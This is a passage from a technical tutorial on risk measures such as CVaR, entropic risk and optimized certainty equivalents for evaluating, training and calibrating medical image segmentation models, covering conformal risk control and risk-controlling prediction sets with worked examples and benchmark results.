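Two institutions must take on two financial losses, X and Y, and toss a fair coin to decide who gets which. Before the toss, each institution faces a mixture of the two losses. If the risk measure is concave in mixtures, the risk of this mixture is at least the average of the risks of X and Y. The institutions can agree in advance that whoever draws X pays an amount a to whoever draws Y. Fair-Coin Compensation holds if the best choice of a makes each institution's risk equal to that average.

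Blier-Wong and colleagues prove that a risk measure is an OCE if and only if it satisfies this condition and two familiar ones. The familiar conditions are that a sure loss has a risk equal to its amount, and that spreading a loss out around the same mean never lowers its risk. Adding monotonicity gives exactly the OCEs with a nondecreasing φ. The mean, CVaR and entropic risk satisfy all four conditions, while mean-variance satisfies all except monotonicity.

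OCEs satisfy Fair-Coin Compensation because the payment a lets each loss have its own reserve. With a common reserve t, an institution that draws X bears X + a, which leaves a loss of X − (t − a) after the reserve. An institution that draws Y bears Y − a, which leaves Y − (t + a). Since t and a can be chosen freely, so can the reserves t − a and t + a, and each loss can have its best reserve. The payment that achieves this is half the difference between the best reserves for Y and X.

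An average of two CVaRs fails because each level requires a different payment. In the paper's example, scaled to losses between 0 and 1, X is always 0 and Y is 0, 0.5 or 1 with equal probability. The best reserve for Y is 0.5 at β = 0.5 and 1 at β = 0.75, so the right payments are 0.25 and 0.5, respectively. Under the average of the two CVaRs, the risk is 0 for X and 0.917 for Y. These two risks average 0.458, but no payment brings the risk after the toss below 0.5.

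Randomization can make a risk disappear from VaR. Suppose that a model misses the whole lesion in 19% of patients at one clinic and misses nothing at another. At β = 0.9, the clinics' VaRs are 1 and 0. If the clinics pool equal numbers of patients, 9.5% of the pool have a loss of 1, and the pool's VaR is 0, although its CVaR is 0.95. A developer could therefore meet a VaR limit by adding easy patients to the test set.

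### Sensitivity to large losses

Herdegen, Khan and Munari (2024), in *Risk, utility and sensitivity to large losses*, call a risk measure sensitive to large losses if every financial position that can lose money has a risk above zero once it is large enough. Entropic risk has this property, but VaR and, more surprisingly, CVaR do not. VaR and CVaR scale in proportion to the position, so a position with zero risk at one size has zero risk at every size.

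An OCE is sensitive to large losses exactly when φ(x)/x grows without limit as x goes to infinity and shrinks to zero as x goes to minus infinity. CVaR is not sensitive in this sense, because its φ(x)/x never exceeds 1/(1 − β).

Herdegen and colleagues show that CVaR is sensitive to large losses when there are no gains to offset them, as with an FNR, which is never negative. CVaR can lose this sensitivity if a hospital defines the loss as a change from current practice. Suppose that a new model raises the FNR by 0.5 in 5% of patients and lowers it by 0.5 in the other 95%. The FNR then rose for half of the worst tenth of patients and fell for the other half, so the CVaR of the change at β = 0.9 is 0. Doubling both changes would leave it at 0. Entropic risk is positive here once γ exceeds about 5.9. A hospital that does not want gains for some patients to cancel harm to others can count every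 gain as zero, which gives a CVaR of 0.25 for the original changes.

### Choosing between CVaR and entropic risk

The same limit protects different groups under the two measures. If entropic risk is at most α, the mean loss in a group with share p is at most

(1/γ) log((exp(γα) − 1 + p) / p),

and it reaches this bound when all members have the same loss and everyone else has none. The table compares the bounds for α = 0.10, with γ = 8.5 because Model A's entropic risk then equals its CVaR at β = 0.9.

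| Group's share of patients | Highest possible mean loss, CVaR at β = 0.9 | Highest possible mean loss, entropic risk at γ = 8.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.10 | 0.31 |
| 5% | 0.20 | 0.39 |
| 2% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1% | 1 | 0.58 |
| 0.1% | 1 | 0.85 |

CVaR is far stricter for groups of a tenth, and entropic risk is stricter for groups below about 2%.

Adding patients on whom two models do equally well can reverse the models' ranking under CVaR, but not under entropic risk. Model C has an FNR of 0.05 in eighteen patients and 0.56 in two, so its CVaR at β = 0.9 is 0.56, slightly worse than Model A's 0.55. If twenty patients are added whose lesions both models find completely, the worst tenth grows to four patients, and the CVaR becomes 0.375 for Model A and 0.305 for Model C. Entropic risk keeps the original ranking because the new patients contribute the same amount to both models' averages of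 exponentials. Blier-Wong and colleagues prove that, among OCEs with a nondecreasing φ, only entropic risk and the mean always preserve the ranking of two losses when each is mixed with the same third loss by a fair coin flip.

CVaR is the better default for a hospital with a commitment to patient groups. Its level specifies the size of a group and its limit specifies the mean loss allowed in that group, so clinicians can debate both. The hospital has to define the patient population before computing CVaR, because easy cases dilute the tail. Entropic risk suits comparisons of models across sites with different numbers of easy cases, and applications where the main concern is a total miss in a very small group.

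A hybrid called entropic value-at-risk adds log(1/(1 − β))/γ to the entropic risk and takes the lowest sum over all γ. It is coherent and has a level β like CVaR's, but it is much stricter, giving about 0.81 for Model A at β = 0.9. It is not an OCE, because the only OCEs that scale with the loss are blends of the mean and one CVaR, and entropic value-at-risk scales with the loss but is not such a blend.

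### Picking the level

To choose β for CVaR, a hospital can start with the size of the smallest group it wants to protect. Li and colleagues wanted good performance for warfarin patients of every race aged 50 or over. The smallest of these groups made up 5% of the data, which corresponds to β = 0.95.

If nobody can agree on a group size, the hospital can use the approach of Li and colleagues, who fix the highest acceptable loss and find the smallest share of patients at which the worst-case mean stays within it. For Model A and an acceptable mean FNR of 0.40, that share is 17.5%, because the worst 3.5 of the twenty patients have a mean of (0.90 + 2.5 × 0.20) / 3.5 = 0.40. Every group of at least that size has a mean FNR of at most 0.40, and the hospital can judge whether that is good enough.

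The amount of labelled data limits how high β can be set. Estimating CVaR with the same precision and confidence as a mean takes 1/(1 − β) times the standard sample size, which is ten times as many cases at β = 0.9 and a hundred times as many at β = 0.99. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* shows that no estimator can avoid this factor in the worst case. Of 800 labelled cases, 80 are in the worst tenth but only eight in the worst hundredth. Futami and Fujisawa (2026) point out in *Information-Theoretic Generalization for Set-Input Optimization-Valued Objectives* that the sample also determines the best reserve, so replacing one patient can change where the tail begins.

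Instead of using a group size, one can choose γ for entropic risk by asking clinicians how many patients with a tenth of the lesion missed would be as bad as one patient with all of it missed. Under the average, the answer is 10. Under entropic risk, it is (exp(γ) − 1) / (exp(0.1γ) − 1), which is about 55 at γ = 3 and nearly 3,700 at γ = 8.5. An answer of 20 corresponds to a γ of about 1.4.

### Whether axioms for money fit harm to patients

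Several of these properties are justified with financial examples. Institutions can settle a coin toss with a side payment, but a patient whose tumour the model missed cannot transfer part of that error to someone else. An investor can hold half of each of two assets, while a patient usually gets one model's segmentation mask. A critic can object that, without the financial justifications, the axioms give a hospital no reason to use an OCE.

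The objection succeeds against Fair-Coin Compensation, the condition that separates OCEs from averages of CVaRs. Where side payments are impossible, a hospital has no ethical ground for rejecting such an average. Its reasons for preferring an OCE are practical, such as having a single reserve to estimate.

However, the guarantees that matter most to patients do not depend on trade. Monotonicity makes sense for any kind of harm. The subgroup bound follows from arithmetic, since no tenth of the patients can have a higher mean loss than the worst tenth. Li and colleagues also offer an ethical basis from outside finance. They treat the loss as something a model distributes among people and cite the philosopher John Rawls's difference principle, which favors the arrangement that is best for the worst-off group. The principle fits imperfectly because Rawls was thinking of social positions, and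 the patients in the worst tenth may have nothing in common except a difficult scan.

Cash additivity is harder to defend because it implies that adding 0.05 to everyone's FNR is equally bad whether the model was already missing 5% of each lesion or 90%. Clinicians who think harm grows faster than the missed share can change the loss and keep the risk measure. A hospital could square the FNR, or use a harm score that jumps when the mask misses more than half of the lesion, and then apply the OCE to that score. The loss then measures how bad a miss is for one patient, while φ sets how much extra weight the worst-served patients get.

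## Training a model against its worst losses

So far, we have used an OCE to score a finished model, but developers can also minimize one during training. Ordinary training, known as empirical risk minimization, adjusts the network's weights θ to lower the average loss over n training images. The loss Lᵢ(θ) of image i is usually a smooth substitute for the FNR, because the FNR itself changes in jumps as pixels cross the cutoff and so gives no direction for adjusting the weights. One such substitute is cross-entropy, which grows without limit as the model becomes more confident in a wrong answer.

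### One step of training

OCE training replaces the average and searches for the network weights and the reserve together:

minimize over θ and t: t + (1/n) Σ φ(Lᵢ(θ) − t).

Each step moves θ against the gradient

(1/n) Σ φ′(Lᵢ − t) ∇Lᵢ,

where ∇Lᵢ is the direction in which image i's loss rises fastest. Ordinary training uses the same sum with every φ′ equal to 1. The step also moves t against its own derivative, 1 − (1/n) Σ φ′(Lᵢ − t).

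For CVaR at β = 0.9, φ′ is 10 for images whose loss exceeds the reserve t and 0 for images whose loss is below it, so only the images with losses above t affect the network. The reserve rises when more than a tenth of the images have losses above it and falls when fewer do, so it moves to VaR. *Statistical Learning with Conditional Value at Risk* (2020) trains this way, after smoothing the kink in φ.

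For entropic risk, the best reserve has a formula, so t drops out. Image i then gets the weight exp(γLᵢ) divided by the average of these exponentials, and no image's weight is ever zero. At the best reserve, the weights are those of the worst patient mix in the dual form. If the losses were Model A's, the three objectives would divide the total weight as follows:

| Objective | Sixteen patients at 0.05 | Three patients at 0.20 | One patient at 0.90 |
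|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 80% | 15% | 5% |
| Entropic risk, γ = 3 | 48% | 14% | 38% |
| CVaR, β = 0.9 | 0% | 50% | 50% |

### Why small batches understate the tail

Networks train on small batches of images, because the whole training set does not fit in memory. For three-dimensional scans a batch may hold only two or four. A simple approach is to compute the CVaR of each batch and follow its gradient, but this estimate is too low on average. Every batch picks the reserve that suits its own losses, and *Large-Scale Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2020) identifies this as the source of the bias: the average of many minimums is at most the minimum of the average. For batches drawn at random from a large population with Model A's losses, the averages at β = 0.9 are:

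| Batch size | 2 | 4 | 10 | 20 | Whole population |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average CVaR of a batch | 0.17 | 0.27 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 0.55 |

In a batch of two, the "worst tenth" is the worse of the two images, which is usually an easy one, so most training steps use patients whose losses are far from the tail. Entropic risk has the same problem to a lesser degree. At γ = 3, its estimates from batches of two average 0.137, while the true value is 0.222.

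Carrying the reserve t over from one batch to the next removes the bias, because the batch total is correct on average when t is fixed. However, the updates are noisy. With t at VaR and β = 0.9, about 81% of batches of two contain no image above the reserve and leave the network unchanged, while the rest update it with tenfold weight on the images above the reserve.

Gupte, Prashanth and Bhat (2026), in *Optimized Certainty Equivalent Risk Minimization Using Samples*, accept the bias and control it with the batch size. They find the best reserve for each batch by bisection, insert it into the gradient formula, and prove that the expected squared error of the gradient shrinks in proportion to 1/m for a batch of m. Their algorithm uses k images in step k, so the error keeps falling. If the OCE is a convex function of θ, its distance from the lowest possible value after n steps is at most a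 constant divided by √n. For neural networks, which are not convex, they prove only that the gradient becomes small at some step, which can happen at a poor solution. Because the batches grow, a thousand steps use about half a million images. With a fixed batch size, the bound on the error stops falling at order 1/m.

The gradient theorem requires a twice-differentiable φ, which excludes plain CVaR. Gupte and colleagues propose two smooth versions. Their "leaky" CVaR gives losses below the reserve a weight that shrinks the further they are below it, instead of dropping to zero. Their "smooth" CVaR uses φ(x) = s log(1 + exp(x/s)), where s is the size of the tail. This formula is flawed because its slope never reaches 1, so no reserve satisfies the condition for a minimum and the OCE equals the mean loss.

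The medical tests use small tables of patient data, not images. On heart disease, the network trained on CVaR reached an accuracy of 0.878, against 0.856 for ordinary training. These figures are consistent with a test set of 90 patients, in which the difference would be two patients. The CVaR network's calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, was 0.372, against 0.098 for ordinary training. If the CVaR network was underconfident throughout, its average confidence was about 0.51. Minimizing the worst cross-entropies could plausibly cause this, because a network that gives every patient a probability near one half never has a large loss. On breast cancer, the network trained on "smooth CVaR" had an accuracy of 0.988, the same as logistic regression. The comparisons report accuracy, calibration and ranking but no tail loss, so they don't show whether the worst-served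 patients benefited.

### Hardness-weighted sampling

Fidon, Ourselin and Vercauteren (2020), in *Distributionally Robust Deep Learning using Hardness Weighted Sampling*, found a way around small batches for entropic risk. They change how often the network sees an image instead of how much the image counts:

1. Keep a list of the most recent loss of every training image.
2. Draw the next batch with probabilities proportional to exp(γ × loss).
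3. Compute the current losses of the drawn images and enter them in the list.
4. Update the network with the gradients of the drawn images.

If every loss in the list were current, these steps would follow the gradient of the entropic risk of the whole training set, even with a batch of two. In practice most are old, so an optional correction multiplies each drawn image's gradient by exp(γ × (new loss − old loss)). Fidon and colleagues clip this factor so that one outdated entry cannot dominate a step. In *Trustworthy Deep Learning for Medical Image Segmentation*, Fidon (2023) puts the extra work at about 0.005% of the time for one training step on brain tumour scans.

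The method also has a link to percentiles, which Fidon, Aertsen and colleagues (2021), in *Distributionally Robust Segmentation of Abnormal Fetal Brain 3D MRI*, derive from the Chernoff bound. For any level l, the share of images with a loss of at least l is at most

exp(−γl) × average of exp(γLᵢ).

Setting this equal to 1 − β and solving for l gives an upper bound on VaR:

VaR ≤ entropic risk + log(1/(1 − β)) / γ.

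The last term does not depend on the network, so lowering the entropic risk lowers the bound. But the bound can be very loose. For Model A at β = 0.9 and γ = 3, it is 0.99, while VaR is 0.20. Lowering the bound therefore does not ensure a lower percentile. In the dual form of entropic risk, the penalty on unequal weights is the Kullback–Leibler divergence multiplied by 1/γ.

Fidon and colleagues prove that the method reaches a point with a small gradient if the network is large enough and the learning rate is small enough. The proof does not cover momentum or the correction for old losses, both of which they used in their medical experiments.

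### Fetal brains and brain tumours

The main medical test used MRI scans of fetal brains. Fidon and colleagues trained nnU-Net, a widely used segmentation system that configures itself to the data, on 177 scans. Only 38 showed an abnormal brain, 28 of them with spina bifida, a defect of the spine that also deforms the brain. They trained one version with the usual sampling and another with hardness-weighted sampling, and changed nothing else. Each version averaged the outputs of five networks. They set γ to 100, so the sampler drew a scan about 148 times as often as one whose loss was 0.05 lower.

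The 2021 study tested both versions on 193 scans, and Fidon's thesis extended the test set to 260. The largest difference was in the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that matters for assessing fetal surgery, in the 112 scans with spina bifida:

| Dice score, in percent | Usual sampling | Hardness-weighted sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 76.8 | 77.8 |
| Median | 87.8 | 87.9 |
| 25th percentile | 80.4 | 82.0 |
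| 10th percentile | 15.8 | 43.3 |
| 5th percentile | 0 | 0 |

The improvement is in the lower part of the distribution, which the method is designed to improve. Scores for normal brains barely fell, with the 5th percentile for white matter going from 90.6 to 90.1. But the jump at the 10th percentile exaggerates the improvement. That percentile falls between scans that fail completely and scans that score around 80, so a few patients can move it a long way. A one-point rise in the mean over 112 scans is a total of 112 points, roughly the gain from raising one or two scans from 0 to 80. Still, Fidon found scans where only the usual version missed the whole cerebellum, and none where the reverse happened.

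Both versions scored 0 on the worst 5% of scans, so if the loss is 1 minus the Dice score, CVaR at β = 0.95 is 1 for both. All of the scans with a missing cerebellum came from one public collection and showed fetuses before surgery. The training set had no scans with that combination, so reweighting it could not have supplied any.

Fidon trained on 268 patients with brain tumours and tested on 125. With the better of two optimizers, the mean Dice score for the enhancing part of the tumour, which lights up with contrast dye, rose from 73.0 to 74.5, and the interquartile range narrowed from 15.6 to 13.8. For the whole tumour, the mean fell from 90.7 to 90.6, and the range widened from 5.4 to 5.9. The interquartile range describes the middle half of patients, so it is weak evidence about the tail. At a γ of 1,000, the mean and median for every region were lower than under ordinary training.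 Fidon suggests, as a hypothesis, choosing γ near the inverse of the standard deviation of the training losses.

Later work on medical images has mostly focused on named groups or on how models adapt to new data. *Understanding-informed Bias Mitigation for Fair CMR Segmentation* (2025) applied group distributionally robust optimization, which minimizes the loss of the group with the highest mean loss, to heart scans. It had to drop the Dice part of the loss because a group's Dice loss is not the average of its members' losses, which made training unstable. *Towards Fair and Robust Volumetric CT Classification* (Johnny, Guda and colleagues, 2026) applies the same approach to chest CT and adds a Kullback–Leibler penalty to keep the weight from collapsing onto a single group. The 2023 thesis *Randomized Dimension Reduction with Statistical Guarantees* addresses scans in which few pixels carry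 a lesion label. Its method, AdaWAC, learns from these scans by requiring the network to give consistent answers on altered copies of the same image, rather than simply giving the scans less weight.

A method can also improve the worst cases without targeting them. *CRISP* (2026) refines segmentations when scans differ from those in training. On non-contrast scans, it raised the average Dice score of the worst 5% from 0.175 to 0.433. The mean over all scans also rose by 0.26, so the worst cases improved about as much as the average. Yeh and colleagues trained the network and the threshold together and obtained fewer false positives on tumour images at the same limit on the false-negative rate.

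### Benchmarks where CVaR training did not help

The broadest comparison is less favorable. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, tested 20 training methods on 12 data sets, three of them chest X-rays. They tuned every method with 16 random settings and repeated the best one with three random seeds. In the hardest setting, no method knew which group an image belonged to. The table gives the accuracy in the worst-served group, in percent:

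| Data set | Ordinary training | CVaR training | Class-balanced sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR (chest X-rays) | 68.6 | 68.0 | 67.5 |
| CXRMultisite (chest X-rays) | 50.1 | 50.2 | 55.0 |
| CheXpert (chest X-rays) | 41.7 | 50.2 | 74.3 |
| MIMICNotes (clinical notes) | 80.4 | 65.6 | 82.6 |
| Average of all 12 data sets | 59.9 | 57.8 | 64.3 |

CVaR training made no real difference on two of the X-ray collections and made results much worse on the clinical notes. On CheXpert it gained 8.5 points, but drawing equal numbers of images from each class gained 32.6. The main problem there was evidently class imbalance, which CVaR addresses only indirectly.

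The rule for when to stop training mattered almost as much. On CheXpert, stopping when overall accuracy was highest left worst-group accuracy 30.9 points below what the best possible stopping point would have given. Stopping when accuracy on the worse of the two classes was highest left it only 0.4 points below. Yang and colleagues also found that models with higher worst-group accuracy tended to have lower worst-case precision, meaning more false alarms among their positive results.

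Newer tests give little reason to change this conclusion, though few of them run CVaR training again. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (February 2026) reused the CheXpert result for CVaR from the benchmark by Yang and colleagues. *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026) found that well-tuned ordinary training matched or beat many specialized fairness methods, and that none of those methods was best on every data set. *Robust Mitigation of Age-Dependent Confounding Effects via Sample-Difficulty Decorrelation* (2026) tested a method related to CVaR training, which trains one model and then trains a second with more weight on the images the first got wrong. With a growing age shift between training and test data, the method's AUC was 2.8 points below that of ordinary training on one chest X-ray collection and 3.6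 points below on another.

The results on X-rays and on fetal brains are compatible. A fetal scan has a graded loss, and the worst cases shared a recognizable anatomy that appeared in a few training examples. Worst-group accuracy counts yes-or-no answers at a fixed cutoff, so a poorly placed cutoff can look like poor training. In *Who Gets Missed in the Tail?* (2026), changing the cutoffs without changing the model's scores reduced the share of rare findings missed on chest X-rays from 87% to 74%, and from 98% to 87% in the worst-served age group. On another collection, one of the reweighted losses the paper tested improved average detection of rare findings but did not reliably protect the worst group.

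### Why training on the tail can fail

Mislabelled images are a likely problem for this kind of training. When the network classifies a mislabelled image correctly, the loss is high and the image falls in the tail. If 5% of the labels are wrong and the network classifies all of those images correctly, they make up half of the worst tenth. At β = 0.9, half of the weight in each step then pushes the network toward wrong answers, compared with 5% in ordinary training.

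Labels for large X-ray collections are prone to such errors. In *Subgroup performance analysis of adaptation strategies for chest X-ray foundation models* (2026), a program extracts the labels from radiologists' reports, and uncertain findings count as negative. Lesion outlines can also be biased. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) found that the marked lesion area in a public set of skin images shrinks as skin tone darkens. Real differences between lesions may explain part of this. But where annotators drew the outline too tightly, a correct mask gets a high loss, and tail-focused training gives the most weight to reducing that loss.

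A different explanation applies to networks large enough to fit every training image. Once all the training losses are zero, so are their mean, CVaR and entropic risk, and the choice between these objectives no longer matters. Fidon cites a 2019 study of image classifiers by Byrd, in which giving some examples extra weight had less effect as training went on. Fidon did not see the effect fade with hardness-weighted sampling and suspects that drawing an image more often acts differently from multiplying its gradient. Segmentation may also be less affected, because unclear borders keep the loss above zero. Group-based training has worked when developers combined it with strong regularization, which keeps the network from fitting every training image.

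Tail-focused training also has less data to learn from. *The Privacy Price of Tail-Risk Learning* (2026) constructs a case in which most images always have zero loss, whatever the network does. Minimizing CVaR is then the same as ordinary training on the remaining images. At β = 0.9, training therefore needs ten times as many cases, just as estimating CVaR does. Real data need not be this extreme, but a hospital with 177 scans has few it can do without.

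### From training images to future patients

A low CVaR on the training images may simply mean that the network has memorized them. Generalization bounds limit how much worse it can do on new cases. *Learning Bounds for Risk-sensitive Learning* gave such bounds for OCEs in 2020, based on how rich the class of possible models is. Futami and Fujisawa instead use I, the amount of information that the network's predictions reveal about which cases it trained on. For losses between 0 and 1, replacing one of n cases changes CVaR by at most 1/((1 − β)n). Their theorem then limits the average gap between the CVaR on held-out cases and on training cases to

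√(2I/n) / (1 − β).

The gap averages zero if the predictions reveal nothing about the training set. If they reveal it completely, I is n log 2, and the limit is 1.18 for the mean and 11.8 for CVaR at β = 0.9. Both limits are uninformative when the loss cannot exceed 1.

Fidon states that hardness-weighted sampling does not guarantee robustness, since every version of the network missed the cerebellum in at least 5% of the spina bifida scans. No other training objective guarantees it either, because a network can reach a CVaR of zero on its training images and still miss a tumour in the next patient. Only labelled cases kept out of training can show how often that happens.

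## Setting a threshold so that the average loss stays below a limit

After training, the network stays fixed, and a hospital can use the calibration set to choose the threshold parameter λ. A higher λ never raises any patient's FNR but enlarges the masks, so the aim is to find the smallest λ at which the average FNR of future patients is at most the risk limit α.

If the hospital picks the smallest λ at which the mean FNR on the calibration set is at most α, the expected FNR for a new patient can be slightly above α, because the hospital fitted λ to the calibration patients. The methods below add a safety margin, and they differ in how large it is and what it guarantees.

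### Conformal risk control

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, in effect add one imaginary patient to the calibration set and give that patient the worst possible loss, 1. If m(λ) is the mean loss of the n real calibration patients, conformal risk control (CRC) takes the smallest λ that satisfies

(n × m(λ) + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

With n = 99 and α = 0.10, the condition becomes 99 × m(λ) + 1 ≤ 10, so the calibration mean must be at most 9/99 ≈ 0.091. The safety margin is (1 − α)/n, which is 0.009 here and about 0.001 with 800 patients. With fewer than nine patients, the imaginary patient alone raises the average loss above 0.10, so no λ satisfies the condition and the hospital has to use the highest λ, which marks everything.

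The proof that the next patient's expected loss is at most α takes three steps:

1. Suppose that somebody already knew the next patient's losses. Let λ′ be the smallest λ at which the mean loss of all n + 1 patients is at most α.
2. The next patient's loss is at most 1, so any λ that satisfies the CRC condition also keeps the mean of all n + 1 patients at or below α. CRC's λ is therefore at least λ′. Because the loss can only fall as λ grows, the next patient's loss at CRC's λ is no higher than at λ′.
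3. The value of λ′ depends on who the n + 1 patients are, but not on their order. Under exchangeability, each of them is equally likely to be the one who comes next. The next patient's expected loss at λ′ is therefore the mean of the n + 1 losses, which is at most α.

The argument assumes nothing about the network or the disease. A poor network gets a valid λ too, but its masks will be large.

The expected loss under CRC is also close to the limit. If the patients are independent and a patient's loss has zero probability of jumping at any fixed λ, the expected loss is at least α − 2/(n + 1). With n = 99 and α = 0.10, the expected loss is between 0.08 and 0.10.

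*A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure* (Bai and Ramdas, October 2026) narrows the remaining gap between the average loss and the limit. Its method calculates how much of the allowed loss CRC leaves unused on each possible set of n + 1 cases, and redistributes it among those cases. The resulting threshold is never more conservative than CRC's, and the guarantee still holds for any exchangeable data. In a test on small everyday photographs, with 50 calibration images and a limit of 15%, the mean loss rose from 14.21% with CRC to 14.95%, and the average prediction shrank from 10.77 candidate labels to 8.92. The gain would probably be smaller with several hundred calibration patients, because CRC's margin is already tiny with that many.

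### The polyp benchmark

Many experiments with these methods use the same images of polyps, growths on the lining of the bowel. In *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets*, Bates, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2021) combined five public colonoscopy collections (Kvasir, Hyper-Kvasir, CVC-ColonDB, CVC-ClinicDB and ETIS-Larib) into a benchmark of 1,781 images with outlined polyps. PraNet, a ready-made segmentation network, scores the pixels. In each trial, the researchers draw 1,000 images at random to calibrate the threshold and test it on the other 781.

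Bates and colleagues calculated the missed share of each polyp separately and averaged over the polyps in the image, but later experiments mostly use the FNR of the whole image. If an image contains one polyp of 900 pixels and another of 100, and the mask misses only the small one, the per-polyp loss is 0.5 but the FNR is 0.1. The per-polyp loss therefore gives small lesions more weight than the FNR does.

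Angelopoulos and colleagues tested CRC on 1,000 random splits with a limit of 0.10 on the FNR. The mean test FNR was 0.0987, with a standard deviation of 0.0114 between splits. Huang and colleagues divide the 1,000 reference images further, using 200 to choose the reserve t of an OCE and 800 for calibration.

Random splitting makes calibration and test images exchangeable by design. The benchmark can therefore show how much a guarantee enlarges the masks, but not whether exchangeability would hold for a hospital's future patients. When Yeh and colleagues applied CRC to PraNet on four of the five collections with an FNR limit of 0.01, the masks covered up to 80% of the healthy pixels.

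### Which calibration set, and which patient

Chance determines which patients are in the calibration set, and therefore which λ the hospital gets. It also determines which patient comes next. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) notes that the expectation in CRC's guarantee averages over both.

Let R(λ) be the mean loss over all the patients the model might meet, and λ̂ the value that the hospital picks. For independent patients, CRC guarantees that

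E[R(λ̂)] ≤ α,

where the average runs over all the calibration sets the hospital might have drawn. But a hospital typically calibrates once and then uses the same λ̂ for thousands of patients. Treating more patients evens out the luck of individual cases, but not the luck of the calibration set. Suppose that half of all calibration sets lead to a mean FNR of 0.05 and the other half to 0.15. CRC's guarantee holds at α = 0.10, and a manufacturer that calibrates its product separately at hundreds of hospitals would see an overall mean of about 0.10. Half of those hospitals would still have a mean FNR of 0.15 for as long as they kept their threshold.

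The spread on the polyp images is much smaller than in this example. If the test results were roughly normally distributed, about 45% of the splits had a mean FNR above 0.10, though part of the variation between splits comes from which 781 images were used for testing.

A hospital that wants assurance about its own threshold needs a different guarantee:

P(R(λ̂) ≤ α) ≥ 1 − δ.

Risk-controlling prediction sets (RCPS) guarantee that, at a confidence of 1 − δ = 0.90, at most one calibration set in ten leads to a mean loss above α. This does not limit how far above α the mean loss can be for those sets, so it does not imply the guarantee of conformal risk control (CRC), which keeps the average over calibration sets at or below the same α. If α = 0.10 and the loss is at most 1, the worst case is a mean loss of 0.10 for nine tenths of the calibration sets and 1 for the rest, which averages 0.19.

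Neither guarantee limits the loss for any individual patient, because R(λ) is an average over patients. The OCE versions of CRC and RCPS replace this average with an OCE.

### Risk-controlling prediction sets

RCPS needs an upper confidence bound on the mean loss, which is a number calculated from the calibration set that is at least R(λ) with probability 1 − δ. The hospital calculates this bound at each λ and chooses the smallest λ for which the bound is below α at that λ and at every higher λ.

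A bound that is reliable at each λ separately is enough here, even though testing many values of λ normally increases the chance of a mistake. Assume that R(λ) is continuous, and let λ* be the largest value at which it equals α. If the hospital picks a λ whose mean loss is above α, that λ must be below λ*. The bound must then also have been below α at λ*, where the true mean loss is exactly α. The probability that the bound is too low at this one fixed value is at most δ, so the probability of picking an unsafe λ is also at most δ. Bates and colleagues assume independent calibration cases, a stronger condition than the exchangeability that CRC requires.

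The simplest bound comes from Hoeffding's inequality. For n independent losses between 0 and 1, the chance that their mean falls at least x below the true mean is at most exp(−2nx²). Setting this equal to δ gives the margin

x = √(log(1/δ) / (2n)).

With δ = 0.10, the margin is 0.108 at n = 99. This exceeds a limit of 0.10, so the hospital could not certify any λ from the data even if the model missed nothing in all 99 patients. It would need at least 116 patients. At n = 800 the margin is 0.038, so the calibration mean has to be below 0.062.

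This version of the inequality is wasteful when the mean loss is low. It allows for a variance of 0.25, the highest possible for losses between 0 and 1, but losses with a mean of 0.10 cannot have a variance above 0.09. A sharper version, also due to Hoeffding, takes this into account. If the true mean is R, the chance of a calibration mean of m or less is at most

exp(−n × [m log(m/R) + (1 − m) log((1 − m)/(1 − R))])

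for any m below R. The table compares the highest calibration means that each method accepts for α = 0.10 and, where a confidence level applies, δ = 0.10.

| Calibration patients | CRC | RCPS, simple Hoeffding bound | RCPS, sharper Hoeffding bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 0.091 | none | 0.042 |
| 800 | 0.099 | 0.062 | 0.078 |
| 10,000 | 0.100 | 0.089 | 0.094 |

CRC's margin shrinks in proportion to 1/n, while the RCPS margins shrink more slowly, in proportion to about 1/√n. A larger margin requires a lower calibration mean and therefore a higher λ, so a hospital that wants confidence in its own threshold has to accept larger masks.

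### Betting against a high mean loss

The sharper Hoeffding bound still uses only the mean calibration loss, so it is no tighter when most patients have similar losses, even though the mean is then more reliable. *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting* (Waudby-Smith and Ramdas, 2020) develops bounds that adapt to the actual spread of the losses. *On the near-optimality of betting confidence sets for bounded means* (2023) notes that the Hoeffding and Bernstein intervals are special cases of the betting approach.

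Imagine a gambler who doubts that the mean loss is as high as some value R. The gambler starts with one unit of money and bets on each calibration patient in turn that the loss will be below R. After i patients, the gambler's wealth is

Wᵢ(R) = (1 − ν₁(L₁ − R)) × … × (1 − νᵢ(Lᵢ − R)),

where Lⱼ is the loss of patient j and νⱼ is the size of the bet. Wealth grows when a loss is below R and shrinks when it is above. If the true mean is R or higher, the bets are fair or unfavourable, so the gambler cannot expect to gain. By a result known as Ville's inequality, the chance that wealth ever exceeds 1/δ is then at most δ. A gambler who turns one unit into more than ten therefore has good evidence, at δ = 0.10, that the mean loss is below R. The upper confidence bound is the lowest R at which wealth exceeds 1/δ at some point.

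The gambler may use earlier patients to set each bet, but not the current one. The version that Bates and colleagues use is

νⱼ = min{1, √(2 log(1/δ) / (n × σ̂²ⱼ₋₁))},

where σ̂²ⱼ₋₁ is an estimate of the variance from the first j − 1 patients, starting at 1/4. When the losses turn out to be similar, the estimate falls and the bets grow.

Suppose that all 99 calibration patients have an FNR of exactly 0.05. At δ = 0.10, the simple Hoeffding bound on the mean is 0.158, the sharper one is 0.111, and the betting bound is 0.074, so only the betting bound certifies a limit of 0.10. Real losses vary more, so the betting bound's advantage is usually smaller.

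Bates and colleagues compared the bounds in simulations with a million repetitions per setting. The betting bound was the tightest for every graded loss distribution they tried. For yes-or-no losses, it was about as good as a combination of the sharper Hoeffding bound and one based on the binomial distribution. They recommend an exact binomial bound for such losses. An approximation based on the normal distribution often fell short of its stated confidence when the mean loss was low. As a rule of thumb, they suggest about 1,000 calibration cases for a limit of 0.10, a few thousand for 0.01 and 10,000 for 0.001. With that many cases, the bound is typically within 10% of the true mean loss.

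### Losses that can rise with λ

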